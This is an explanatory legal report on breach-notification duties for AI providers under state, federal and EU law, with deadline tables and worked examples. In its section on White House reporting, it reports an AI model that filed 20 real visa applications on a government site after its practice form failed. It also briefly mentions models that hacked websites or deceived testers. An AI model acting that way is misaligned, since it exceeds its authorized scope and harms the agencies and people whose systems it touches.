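Companies usually store passwords as hashes, which are scrambled versions that software can check but cannot directly reverse. A thief may still recover a weak password by hashing millions of guesses and looking for a match. If someone stole email addresses and hashed passwords, lawyers could disagree about whether the thief had acquired passwords "that would permit access to an online account". The answer would probably depend on how well the company had hashed them.

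### Whether harm is likely

California has no risk-of-harm test, as DWT's *California* notes. A company there cannot avoid giving notice by arguing that the thief is unlikely to use the data.

New York has a narrow exemption for accidental disclosures by someone with permission to see the information. It applies if the company reasonably determines that misuse or financial harm is unlikely. If the disclosure involved online logins, the company must also consider emotional harm. The company must put its reasoning in writing and keep it for five years. If the accident affected more than 500 New Yorkers, it must send the document to the attorney general within ten days of the determination. The exemption might apply if an engineer emailed a file of named users' health questions to the wrong business customer and the customer deleted it unread, but it would not apply if a hacker stole the same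 file.

Alaska's exemption also covers hacks. A company doesn't have to notify the people affected if, after an appropriate investigation, it finds no reasonable likelihood of harm to them. It must document the finding and notify the attorney general, but that notice is confidential, so the people affected might never learn that the company had considered whether to tell them.

Oklahoma includes the test in its definition of a breach. The incident must have caused identity theft or other fraud, or the company must reasonably believe that it has or will. This is narrower than a test for harm in general, because a stolen record might badly embarrass someone or lead to them losing a job without helping anyone commit fraud.

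A company would take a considerable legal risk by relying on the harm test in a case like the theft of Uber's driver's licenses, where much can depend on the thief's motives. A lawyer could argue that the group Fireworks blamed for its first intrusion, which resells access to AI models, wants access keys and has no interest in impersonating drivers. But the group could sell the license images to someone else for use in fraud. Uber's statement that it had found no misuse so far would not rule out later misuse, because a thief can wait months before using or selling a license.

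### Accounts, invoices and access keys

The table shows how the three statutes apply to data that AI providers have lost or could lose, assuming an intruder copied it in readable form.

| What the intruder took | Notice in California? | Notice in New York? | Notice in Oklahoma? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and email addresses | No | No | No |
| Billing records without card, bank or tax numbers | No | No | No |
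| API keys | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Chats that reveal an illness but contain no name | No | Yes, if something else identifies the user | No |
| Ordinary photographs | No | No | No |
| Photographs of driver's licenses | Yes | Yes | Yes, if fraud is likely |
| A staff forum about model design | No | No | No |

The Mixpanel case is the easiest, because a duty to notify would be hard to find in either California or New York. The stolen dataset contained names without any accompanying sensitive item, and email addresses without passwords. It also contained approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers, which are not on either state's list. OpenAI ruled out the loss of session tokens, the temporary codes that keep a user logged in.

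Fireworks lost invoices, balances and usage logs, none of which is on the lists. An invoice that showed a customer's bank account number could count, though. In California, the number would count only if the thief also took a code required to use the account. In New York, it could count alone if a thief could use it to access the money. Lawyers might disagree about whether a bank would accept a payment request with just the number and the name.

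The statutes also protect individuals, so a company's own bank details do not count, but a freelance programmer's might. Records of payments to workers are riskier for a provider than records of payments from customers. For example, a data-labeling firm that pays thousands of freelancers may hold their tax identification numbers, which for many Americans are their Social Security numbers.

API keys fit the definitions badly. Someone with a stolen key can get into an account and run up a large bill, just as with a stolen password, but the statutes refer to a username or email address combined with a password or security answer, and software usually presents the key alone. The key's owner could argue that a key stored next to an email address works as a password. The company could reply that the legislature chose specific words and could have added access keys when it amended the list. Many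 keys also belong to companies, which the statutes do not protect.

Wyoming may be an exception. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, its list includes "shared secrets or security tokens" when they come with a person's name. An API key arguably qualifies. Wyoming requires notice only if misuse has occurred or is reasonably likely, which would be easy to show if the thief belonged to a group that resells access to AI models. An individual programmer in Wyoming might therefore be entitled to notice of a stolen key even though one in California is not.

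If someone uses a stolen key to open a store of driver's licenses, the owner of that data must give notice because of the licenses, even if losing the key alone would not require it.

### Chats and photographs

California and New York define medical information in nearly the same words. Both definitions cover a person's past health, any physical or mental condition, and "treatment or diagnosis by a health care professional". A user who tells a chatbot about panic attacks is describing a mental condition. The words "by a health care professional" are more naturally read as limiting only treatment and diagnosis, but a company could argue that they limit the whole definition and that users' descriptions of their own symptoms therefore do not count.

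The missing name is a bigger obstacle. In California, a chat that reveals an illness but contains no name is not personal information, even if a friend of the author would easily recognize it. In New York, it could be private information if it included an email address, an account number or something else that identifies the author. It is debatable whether a combination of clues, such as a job title and a small town, would be enough.

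A thief could also take two files, one with chats labeled by user number and another that matches the numbers to names. A company might argue that neither file contains a name "in combination with" medical information. That argument would be weak if the same thief had both files.

*Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that most of the stolen Notion transcripts could not be attributed, so some could be. A chat may also name someone other than its author. If a user gives a sister's full name and describes her cancer treatment, the sister would be the one entitled to a notice because the information is about her, though the provider has no account or address for her and may not know that she exists.

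Passwords are simpler, because California does not require a name with them. If a user pasted an email address and its password into a chat, theft of that chat would be enough to count as a breach. The coding-agent records that Cursor lost also contained credentials. If these were API keys, the company could make the arguments described above, but it probably could not if they were ordinary logins belonging to individuals.

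A bank or hospital usually keeps Social Security numbers and diagnoses in labeled columns, so it can quickly identify whose information a thief took. An AI provider that loses a million chats has to search free text in many languages for names, illnesses and passwords. An AI model could do the search, but it would miss some of these details and wrongly flag other text. Because the duty covers information that the company reasonably believes someone acquired, lawyers could dispute how thorough the search has to be. Oklahoma's definition covers personal information kept "as part of a database" about multiple people, and a company could claim that its stored chats are not such a database.

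California excludes photographs from biometric data "unless used or stored for facial recognition purposes". A vacation picture that a user uploads to a chatbot is therefore not biometric data, but a selfie that a company keeps to match a face against an identity card may be. New York has no express rule for photographs, but it covers a "digital representation of biometric data" used to establish someone's identity. A lawyer could argue that an identity-check selfie is one, and the company could answer that a picture is only the raw material from which software measures a face. New York also lists voice prints, so a provider that recognizes users by their voices has more to report than one that only keeps recordings.

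Some photographs count because of what they show. A picture of a rash, stored with the patient's full name, is arguably information about a physical condition. A picture of a driver's license contains both the name and the number. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) describes a proposed class action that a former Uber driver, Michal Komorski, filed on November 17, 2026. He alleges that the intruder reached license images and information extracted from them. The image alone should be enough, but the extracted information makes it harder to argue that a number in a picture doesn't count as a number in a database.

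### Design secrets and other losses outside the list

The design details that a hacker took from OpenAI's staff forum are not personal information in any of these states. Employees have the same protection as customers, but a forum post with an employee's name is no more sensitive under the statute than the Mixpanel data. The result would change if the hacker had also taken employees' forum passwords, or if an employee had discussed a medical condition there. The press reports mention nothing of that kind.

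For the same reason, these statutes don't cover source code, unfinished models or test results. Model weights contain no list of names and Social Security numbers, though training data can. Losing a single named Californian's driver's license number would require notice, but a company could lose a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and owe none under these statutes, because the duty doesn't depend on the value of what was stolen.

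Even a theft of information about people may not count as a breach under state law. The California list does not include political opinions, sexual preferences or private quarrels, so a stolen dataset of these would not qualify, even if it gave the users' full names. A health detail would qualify if it appeared with the name.

### Notices that the law did not require

Uber's notice to its drivers is the clearest example of a legally required notice, because all of these statutes cover a name combined with a driver's license number. According to Claims Journal, Uber wrote in the notice that the incident affected about 1,873 Rhode Island residents, and it included instructions for residents of five other jurisdictions, including New York.

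Neither California nor New York would have required OpenAI's emails about Mixpanel, which the company said it sent for transparency. Braintrust told every administrator with stored keys about its incident "as a precaution", according to Security Affairs' *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*. By then it had confirmed one affected customer, and three more had reported suspicious increases in their use of AI models. A security executive interviewed by SecurityWeek thought that Braintrust probably held keys for companies such as Dropbox and Stripe. Those companies had no right to be told under a statute about individuals' personal information.

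Customers may have a contractual right to be told about an attack. Business customers often require a supplier to report any security incident that affects their data, and the parties can define an incident as broadly as they like, so a contract could cover API keys, anonymous chats or model weights. People who use a free chatbot usually lack the bargaining power to negotiate such terms.

Some announcements mix these reasons. Hugging Face published an account of its July 2026 intrusion before it had finished checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It promised to contact affected parties directly "as required". The post seems to have been voluntary, but the promise could also cover notices required by statute or contract. Notion's warnings probably had mixed reasons too. A few transcripts may have contained a named person's illness or a working login, but Notion warned all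 affected customers without sorting them by state law.

The difference affects any count of breaches at AI companies that relies on official records. A search of state databases would find Uber's notice but could easily miss the Mixpanel and Braintrust incidents, because a company that gives notice voluntarily usually has no duty to send the state a copy.

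## Who must be told, by whom and how soon

When a theft of data counts as a breach, the law of each affected person's home state determines whom the company must tell, wherever its offices or servers are. The business that owns the data usually has to notify those people. A host that merely stores the data usually has to tell only the owner.

### The law of each person's home state

The California and New York statutes require notice only to those states' residents. The Texas statute covers any individual, but if that person lives in another state with its own breach law, the company may give notice under that state's rules, according to the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*. A business headquartered in Wisconsin must try to notify everyone affected, wherever they live.

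AI providers often do not know where their users live. A chatbot company may have only an email address and the rough location of an internet connection, which can be misleading if the user was traveling. Weeks after discovering a breach, a business may still not know which states the affected people live in, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report. It may be easier to send every affected user a notice that meets the strictest state's requirements.

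### Data owners and data holders

In California, a business that "owns or licenses" personal information (the "data owner" in this report) must notify the people concerned. A business that maintains information it does not own (the "data holder") must notify the data owner "immediately following discovery", according to the statute text published by CalMatters (2025).

The same company can own some data and hold other data for its customers. Fireworks presumably owns the billing records it keeps about its customers and holds the datasets they upload. If an employee of an accounting firm pastes a client's name and Social Security number into ChatGPT Business, the firm probably owns that information and OpenAI holds it. If a thief took the chat, OpenAI would have to tell the firm, and the firm would have to tell the client.

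Ownership is less clear when someone uses a chatbot privately, because the California section defines neither "owns" nor "licenses". OpenAI could argue that users own their chats. It would still have to tell the user, as the owner, about a theft. But if the chat named the user's sister and described her cancer treatment, OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to find and tell her.

A supplier can also cause a breach without holding the data. The intruder used Fireworks' credentials to open storage that Uber had set up, so Fireworks could argue that it did not maintain the driver's licenses stored there and had no statutory duty to tell Uber about them. It told Uber within three days anyway, and their contract may have required it to.

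States differ on how quickly a holder must give notice. California and Texas require immediate notice but set no number of days. Maryland allows at most ten days, according to the Maryland General Assembly. New York also requires immediate notice, and in December 2024 it added a 30-day limit, which Perkins Coie describes as a clarification. The word "immediately" is still in the statute, so a host that treated the limit as permission to wait a month would be taking a risk.

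Wisconsin requires a business that holds personal information it does not own to tell the owner of a breach only if the two have no contract, according to the Wisconsin Legislature. AI hosts nearly always have contracts with their customers, so those contracts would have to cover breaches. However, the state's duty to notify the people affected applies to businesses that maintain personal information in the ordinary course of business in Wisconsin, and does not mention ownership. A host might therefore have to notify Wisconsin residents itself.

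Wyoming has a more practical rule. The owner and holder may agree on which of them will send a single notice, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. If they do not agree, the one with the direct business relationship sends it.

### Where the days are lost

Suppose a car-rental app uses an AI model to read its customers' driver's licenses. The app's maker rents the model from an inference host, which rents its machines from a cloud company. An intruder breaks into the cloud company and copies files from the host's machines.

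The cloud company can see which machines the intruder reached and who rents them. It probably cannot tell what the files contain, and it may never have heard of the app. It tells the host, which has to find out which of its customers had files on those machines and tell the app maker. The app maker opens the files, finds names and license numbers, looks up addresses and writes to the drivers. Each company has to wait for the one before it, and each may want its lawyers to read the message before it goes out.

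California's rule fits this chain poorly. It requires a holder of data to notify the owner, but the cloud company knows only the host, which is itself a holder. The cloud company could say that it told the only customer it had. The drivers would be no better off if the host then took two weeks to pass the message on.

Fireworks' second incident, which Greig described, had the same structure. Fireworks detected the intruders on October 24, 2026, a day after they attacked its cloud provider. It warned Notion on November 6 that real customer data might be involved, 13 days after it discovered the second incident and 31 days after it discovered the first. Notion has not said which incident exposed its data. Most of the delay came before Fireworks told Notion, which contacted its own customers three days after the warning.

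Such delays can add up despite deadlines. Data Protection Report explains that in California, the owner's 30 days start when the holder's notice arrives. If a host took three weeks to tell an app maker about a breach, the app maker would still have 30 days to tell drivers, who might not hear until 51 days after the host discovered the breach.

### Thirty, forty-five or sixty days

California used to require businesses to notify people of a breach "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay". On January 1, 2026, Senate Bill 446 replaced that standard with a limit of 30 calendar days. According to LegiScan's *CA SB446* (2025), nobody voted against the bill in the final vote of either chamber. The law firm Pillsbury reported that Senator Melissa Hurtado, who wrote the bill, argued that without a deadline people might not hear about a breach for months, or even a year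 or more. New York had adopted its own 30-day limit in December 2024.

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's summary counts 20 states with a numeric deadline and 31 jurisdictions without one. But its detailed pages give Maine a 30-day limit, as does Pillsbury, and Maryland a 45-day limit. The table lists both states with these deadlines, which leaves 29 jurisdictions without a numeric one.

| Latest notice to affected people | Jurisdictions |
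|---|---|
| 30 days (6 states) | California, Colorado, Florida, Maine, New York, Washington |
| 45 days (11 states) | Alabama, Arizona, Indiana, Maryland, New Mexico, Ohio, Oregon, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Wisconsin |
| 60 days (5 states) | Connecticut, Delaware, Louisiana, South Dakota, Texas |
| No number | The other 28 states and the District of Columbia |

States that set no numeric deadline typically require notice "without unreasonable delay" or as quickly as possible. A company that had to search a million chats for names could defend a two-month wait, and a regulator would have to show that the company could have worked faster. Regulators sometimes succeed, as in Massachusetts, which has no numeric deadline. In August 2025 its attorney general obtained $795,000 from a property management company that had delayed notices and protected personal information poorly, according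 to Pillsbury.

A 30-day limit looks like a large change. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse examined California notices from 2020 to 2025 that gave the dates of both the breach and the notice, and found that only about 10% would have met the limit. That figure is probably too low, because it appears to count from the breach, whereas the legal deadline counts from discovery, which can come months later.

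Texas gives a company 60 days to notify individuals and, if the breach involves at least 250 Texans, 30 days to notify the attorney general. Data Protection Report and the Daily Journal both wrongly list Texas among the states that require notice to residents within 30 days, probably because the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 768* cut the attorney general's deadline from 60 days to 30 in September 2023. DWT's *Data Breach Notification Law Update* (2023) confirms that the change did not alter the deadline for notifying residents.

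### Which government offices must hear

A company that has to notify more than 500 Californians about one breach must send the state attorney general a sample of the notice within 15 days of notifying them. California has required the sample since 2012, and SB 446 added the deadline.

In New York, a company that must notify even one resident of a breach must also tell the attorney general, the department of state and the state police how many people were affected and what it is telling those people. An earlier wording of the law also seemed to require every business to report to the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Perkins Coie writes that this confused companies outside finance until a February 2025 amendment limited the requirement to firms the department regulates.

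Texas requires more detail. The company must describe the breach, say how many Texans were affected and how many it has already written to, and explain what it has done and still plans to do in response. The attorney general must publish a list of these reports and update it within 30 days of receiving a new one. Maryland requires a company to report to the attorney general before it notifies anyone else, while Wisconsin's breach statute requires no report to the attorney general.

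### When the clock starts

A company usually learns about a breach in stages. An alert goes off, then someone confirms an intrusion, then investigators find that the intruder copied files, and finally someone finds personal information in them. Weeks can pass between the first stage and the last, so the stage at which a reporting deadline starts to run can matter as much as the number of days it allows.

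California's 30 days run from "discovery or notification of the data breach". Since a breach means the acquisition of data that compromises personal information, a company can argue that finding an intruder does not by itself start the 30 days. Wisconsin's 45 days start when the business learns that someone acquired personal information. In Texas, both deadlines start when the company "determines that the breach occurred", which seems to allow some time for investigation. Maine's 30 days start only after the company has also identified the scope of the breach.

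By contrast, guidance from Connecticut's attorney general, quoted by Data Protection Report, says the state's 60 days start when a company "becomes aware of suspicious activity". This applies even if the company does not yet know what personal information the intruder reached. A 60-day limit counted this way could end sooner than a 30-day limit that starts after a long investigation.

Under a 30-day rule, whether Uber notified its drivers on time would depend on when the period began. Uber dated its notice 32 days after Fireworks' warning, but 28 days after establishing that the intruder had reached personal information. The notice would therefore be late if the period began with the warning. Uber could also have had a lawful reason for delay in California.

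### Lawful reasons for delay

All four states in the example below allow a company to delay notice for law enforcement. In California, New York and Texas, the company may wait if a law enforcement agency determines that notice would impede a criminal investigation, but it must give notice once the agency lifts its objection. Wisconsin also lets an agency ask for a delay to protect homeland security. A company that receives such a request there may not publicize the theft without the agency's permission, which could stop an AI provider from posting even a general warning on its website.

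California and Texas also allow a company the time it needs to determine the scope of the breach and restore its systems. New York did too until a December 2024 amendment removed the allowance, according to LexBlog. New York's 30-day limit is therefore much stricter than California's. An AI provider that needs seven weeks to search free-text chats could use this allowance to delay notice in California, but in New York it would have to notify the people it had found so far and continue searching.

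Data Protection Report argues that shorter deadlines do not necessarily improve notices, because even a company with ample resources may not know after several weeks what an intruder took. Notion's experience supports this, since an immediate notice would have wrongly told its customers that the stolen data was artificial. But California's exception for companies still determining the scope could make the deadline ineffective if every company claimed it. The word "necessary" gives the attorney general a basis for objecting. A company that wanted to rely on the exception would benefit from keeping a dated record of what it still had to find out.

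### A breach discovered on March 1, 2027

Suppose the host behind the car-rental app discovers on March 1, 2027, that an intruder has copied the names and driver's license numbers of 600 Californians, 600 New Yorkers, 300 Texans and 200 people in Wisconsin. All four states' notification laws cover this combination of data. The thief is likely to use the records for fraud, so Wisconsin's exemption for breaches without a material risk of identity theft or fraud does not apply. No police agency asks for the notices to be delayed.

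The middle column shows the deadlines if the host owns the records, for example because it collected licenses to check its own customers' identities. The last column shows the deadlines if the app maker owns the records and the host tells it on March 8.

| Who must be told | Host owns the records | App maker owns them |
|---|---|---|
| The app maker | – | Immediately; March 31 at the latest under New York law |
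| California residents | March 31 | April 7 |
| California attorney general | April 15, if the letters go out on March 31 | April 22, if the letters go out on April 7 |
| New York residents | March 31 | March 31 or April 7 |
| New York's three state offices | No separate date; must not delay the letters | No separate date; must not delay the letters |
| Texas attorney general | March 31 | April 7 |
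| Texas residents | April 30 | May 7 |
| Wisconsin residents | April 15 | April 22 |

If the host knew on March 1 whose records the intruder had copied, it may already have broken the law in the last column, because a week is probably too long to count as "immediately".

New York has two possible deadlines because its 30 days run from when "the breach has been discovered", and the law doesn't specify by whom. If the host's discovery counts, the app maker has only 23 days left when it hears. The app maker could argue that the host's discovery doesn't count, because a host that took its full 30 days to pass on the news would leave the owner no time to meet its own deadline. That seems the better argument, but the app maker would be safer aiming for the earlier date, March 31.

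The Texas dates assume that the app maker determines on March 8 that a breach occurred. If it first had to open the files and found the license numbers on March 15, it could argue that the deadlines are April 14 for notifying the attorney general and May 14 for notifying residents. In Wisconsin, the host might owe its own notice by April 15 because it maintained the records.

The app maker would probably send all 1,700 letters at once. If it did so on March 31 and reported to Texas and New York the same day, it would then only have to send California its sample by April 15. Waiting until each state's deadline would save little work and would mean that Texans heard about the theft 30 days after Californians.

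### Reaching the people affected

A notice in California must be titled "Notice of Data Breach" and set out what happened, what information was involved, what the company is doing and what the reader can do. It must list the types of personal information and give the date of the breach if the company can determine it. It does not have to name the supplier that lost the data.

If a breach exposed Social Security or driver's license numbers, a company that was "the source of the breach" must offer in its notice at least 12 free months of any appropriate identity-theft services. In the example, the app maker sends the notice but could say that the host or the cloud company was the source. The host was arguably the source but does not have to write to Californians. The drivers might therefore have no statutory right to the free services, although many companies would offer them anyway, as Uber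 did.

New York allows an ordinary email notice only if the person has expressly agreed to receive notices electronically, even though email is the obvious way to reach users of an AI product. A company without postal addresses could ask to use substitute notice, which combines email, a website posting and an announcement to major statewide media. California and New York allow substitute notice if the company lacks enough contact information, would have to spend more than $250,000 on notice, or would have to notify more than 500,000 people. Substitute notice may be the only way to reach someone whose illness a relative described in a chat, but that person would have to guess that a public announcement about a chatbot applied to them.

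### Penalties and joint investigations

The penalties in the breach statutes are modest for a large AI company. In New York, if a company knowingly or recklessly broke the law, a court may fine it the greater of $5,000 or up to $20 for each notice it failed to send. The per-notice fines cannot total more than $250,000, an amount they would reach at 12,500 people. For the 600 New Yorkers in the example, the fine could be up to $12,000. The attorney general can also recover the losses people suffered because they did not get a notice.

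In Texas, a company that fails to take reasonable steps to notify people owes up to $100 per person per day, with a limit of $250,000 per breach. At the maximum rate, a company that failed to notify 300 people would reach that limit on the ninth day. The state can also seek between $2,000 and $50,000 for each violation of the chapter. According to Mondaq, California's SB 446 did not expand enforcement authority in that state.

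Companies have more to fear from an investigation by many states at once. Pillsbury cites a survey of state privacy enforcement from 2020 to 2024, which found that attorneys general brought over 90% of their data breach actions jointly. A joint action lets states share the investigative work, and it can add claims about weak security or misleading statements to a claim about late notice. However, the company may find it simpler to negotiate one settlement than many separate ones.

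A misleading notice can cost more than a late one. Pillsbury reports that in 2024 California's attorney general obtained $6.75 million from a software company that had misled the public about the full impact of a breach. An AI provider that announces early that it has "no evidence" of stolen customer data should therefore correct the statement promptly if it later finds evidence. Pillsbury also reports that New York's Department of Financial Services imposed a $2 million fine in August 2025, partly for failure to report an incident within 72 hours. That deadline applies to the financial firms the department regulates, so most AI providers would not face it.

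### Lawsuits by the people affected

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counts 24 jurisdictions where people can sue over a violation of the breach notification law itself. California is one of them, but New York, Texas and Wisconsin are not. In Wisconsin, a failure to notify can still serve as evidence in a negligence case.

It can be hard to prove that a delay caused a loss. Maryland, for example, requires an actual injury or loss. A driver whose letter came three weeks late would have a good case if a thief took out a loan in the driver's name during those weeks, but a much weaker one if the thief did so the day after the theft or never used the license.

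Californians can avoid this problem by suing under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which doesn't require them to prove a financial loss. They can sue a business if a thief took certain unencrypted personal information because the business failed to maintain reasonable security. Since January 2025, a court can award between $107 and $799 per person per incident, or the person's actual loss if that is greater. The state adjusts these amounts for inflation in January of odd-numbered years, so new ones should apply in the March 2027 example. At the current amounts, the 600 Californians could receive between $64,200 and $479,400 in total. A company could owe this even if it sent every notice on time, because the claim concerns its security.

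The proposed class action over Uber drivers' licenses, filed in November 2026, is against Fireworks, a company the drivers had no contract with. Californians seeking these statutory damages from a host would have to show that the act's security duty applied to the host as well as to the company that collected their data. If courts accept that argument, a host could face large claims from people it had no duty to notify.

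## Reports owed to investors, federal agencies and European regulators

State breach laws protect individuals, so the theft of model weights alone rarely triggers them. Other rules, some of which would cover stolen weights, require reports to investors, security agencies and regulators.

### Investors in listed companies

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to report material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which is used for news that cannot wait for the next quarterly report. According to the law firm Cooley, a company must determine whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay" and, if it is, file the report within four business days of that determination. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Adopts Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules for Public Companies* explains that the report must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing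 and its likely impact on the company.

The four days start when the company determines that the attack is material to its business, not when it finds the intruder. A company could take two weeks to assess a theft and still file on time, if two weeks was reasonable. It can also delay filing if the US Attorney General determines that immediate disclosure would pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. AT&T received two delays under this exception.

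The SEC's definition of an incident is broad enough to cover stolen weights. It includes an unauthorized event that jeopardizes the confidentiality of any information on systems the company owns or uses, so weights on rented machines count too. It is harder to determine whether the theft is material, which under Supreme Court decisions means that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

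When the SEC adopted the rule in 2023, it compared losing "a factory in a fire" with losing "millions of files", according to ITPro Today's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Requirements*. The comparison only partly fits the theft of model weights. Unlike a factory owner after a fire, the developer still has its own copy of the model and can go on serving customers, but it has lost exclusive control. A rival with the weights could offer the same model without paying to train it, or study it to improve its own, and the developer has no way of getting every copy back. If criminals misused the model, the developer might also face lawsuits or new restrictions. Investors could therefore lose money even if the thief took no personal data.

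Some thefts of weights would not be material. Developers replace their models often, so an old model may bring in little revenue. A thief also needs expensive hardware to run a large model, and most businesses would not knowingly buy access to a stolen one. It would be much harder to argue that the theft of a developer's best unreleased model was immaterial.

Whether a theft is material also depends on the company's size and business. Alphabet, Google's parent, earns most of its revenue from advertising and might reasonably decide that the theft of one model was immaterial. Anthropic would have a harder time arguing this about a comparable model, because it sells little besides its models. The danger to the public could be the same in both cases, so materiality is a poor measure of which thefts a government needs to hear about.

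Anthropic has only recently come under this rule, having begun trading on November 19, 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the model developer xAI, went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were already public. Foreign companies with shares listed in the United States, such as Alibaba, use Form 6-K instead. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, they must furnish information about a material incident if they disclose it, or have to disclose it, abroad.

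Private companies do not file these reports. Fireworks was still discussing private funding in November 2026, and OpenAI was private when a hacker got into its staff forum in 2023. Securities fraud law still applies when a private company sells shares, so hiding a serious theft from a prospective investor could be illegal. Even if the company tells the investor, other people may not find out.

Some companies report an incident before deciding whether it is material. In January 2024, Microsoft reported the Midnight Blizzard intrusion under Item 1.05 but said it had not yet determined whether the effect on its finances was likely to be material. A developer whose model weights were stolen could do the same, which would give investors earlier but less certain information.

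### Critical infrastructure and the unfinished federal rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), passed in 2022, is meant to keep the federal government informed of cyber attacks across the economy. It directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write a rule requiring reports from companies in sectors such as energy, health care and information technology. A company would have to report a covered incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

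No AI company had to file such a report as of November 10, 2026. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent it on October 1, 2026 to the White House, where it was still under review. Only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA, though others could do so voluntarily.

The scope of the final rule is uncertain. The government had not published the draft when the law firm Wiley wrote *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* in October. Many companies had asked for a narrower rule, and CISA held town halls in June 2026 to hear more from them. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) suggested that those meetings might indicate what CISA would change.

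CISA's (2024) proposal would probably have covered the largest AI providers. The sectors it listed included information technology, according to JD Supra. Within those sectors, it would have covered any company above the federal size limit for a small business, which varies by industry and is measured in either employees or revenue, according to King & Spalding. It would also have covered some smaller companies because of what they do.

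The theft of model weights could qualify as a "substantial" incident under the proposal in two ways. The proposal's list of such incidents, reproduced by Mondaq, begins with a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's system or network. Copying a leading model seems to fit, although a company could argue that the loss of one file was not a substantial loss for the whole system. The list also includes unauthorized access to any nonpublic information through a compromised cloud provider or other supplier. That wording does not require a substantial loss, so a theft through a supplier would be easier to classify as substantial than a direct break-in.

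In Fireworks' second incident, intruders reached datasets through a cloud provider. If the proposed rule had been in force and covered Fireworks, the company would have had to report the incident to CISA by about October 27, 2026, nearly two weeks before the public heard about it. CISA would not have published the report, but it could have warned other companies that used the same cloud provider.

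AI companies that work for the government may face a separate deadline. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, reported that upcoming rules would require contractors to report breaches within 72 hours. The rules cover "controlled unclassified information", meaning government information that is sensitive but not secret. A developer's own commercial weights would not ordinarily qualify, but a model trained on such information might.

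### The White House demand for immediate disclosure

In October 2026 the White House said that AI companies had to report incidents to the government immediately, without waiting for CIRCIA. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was practicing on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered this in late September and reported it to the department on October 8. None of the applications went through.

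The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It called the process "not optional". But Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) noted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be.

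Stolen weights are arguably an incident involving a model, but the task force was responding to a model's behavior, and it did not define "incident" or "immediately" in its statement. The statement is not a statute or regulation, so ignoring it would not in itself break the law. A company that did so would still risk angering officials with real powers, including the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who helps lead the task force.

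The task force soon put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of designing a way for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Federal agencies also published incident practices, but these were voluntary. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

### The Federal Trade Commission

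The FTC can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. This power covers most AI providers but does not generally require them to report a breach by a set date. The FTC usually investigates after an incident whether the company's security and public statements were acceptable.

On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation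 could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

These demands followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, but they do not establish that either company broke the law. Because of such demands, a company may have to hand over internal records of an incident it never had a duty to report.

The FTC could bring a deception case after a theft of weights if the developer had misled consumers about its security. An unfairness case would be harder, because the FTC would have to show that poor security caused or was likely to cause substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and that benefits did not outweigh the harm. Harm to the developer's profits would not be enough. The agency could argue that criminals would use a stolen model against the public, but it would need evidence linking the weak security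 to that harm.

Some AI products may fall under a narrower FTC rule with a deadline. The Health Breach Notification Rule applies to companies that keep personal health records but aren't covered by the main federal health privacy law. They must notify affected consumers within 60 days of discovering a breach and, if it affects at least 500 people, tell the FTC at the same time. The rule could cover a chatbot that collects a user's records from several clinics. The theft of the chatbot's weights alone would almost certainly not require notice, because the rule protects identifiable health information.

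### Europe's 72-hour rule for personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers far more information than the state laws. It applies to personal data, which means any information about an identified or identifiable person. Names, email addresses and many private chats therefore count, even if they don't include a Social Security number or diagnosis. The regulation applies to companies established in the European Union and to companies elsewhere that offer services to people there.

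Under the GDPR, a company that decides why and how to use personal data (a "controller") must report a breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. It need not report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the affected people directly. A supplier that handles the data for the controller must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay.

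The Mixpanel theft triggered no clear duty to report in California or New York, but it probably would have under this rule. The stolen names, email addresses and approximate locations are all personal data in Europe, and OpenAI itself warned of phishing, so it would have had difficulty arguing that the theft was unlikely to put European users at risk. A controller can send details in stages, which makes the 72-hour limit easier to meet. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches likely to pose a high risk.

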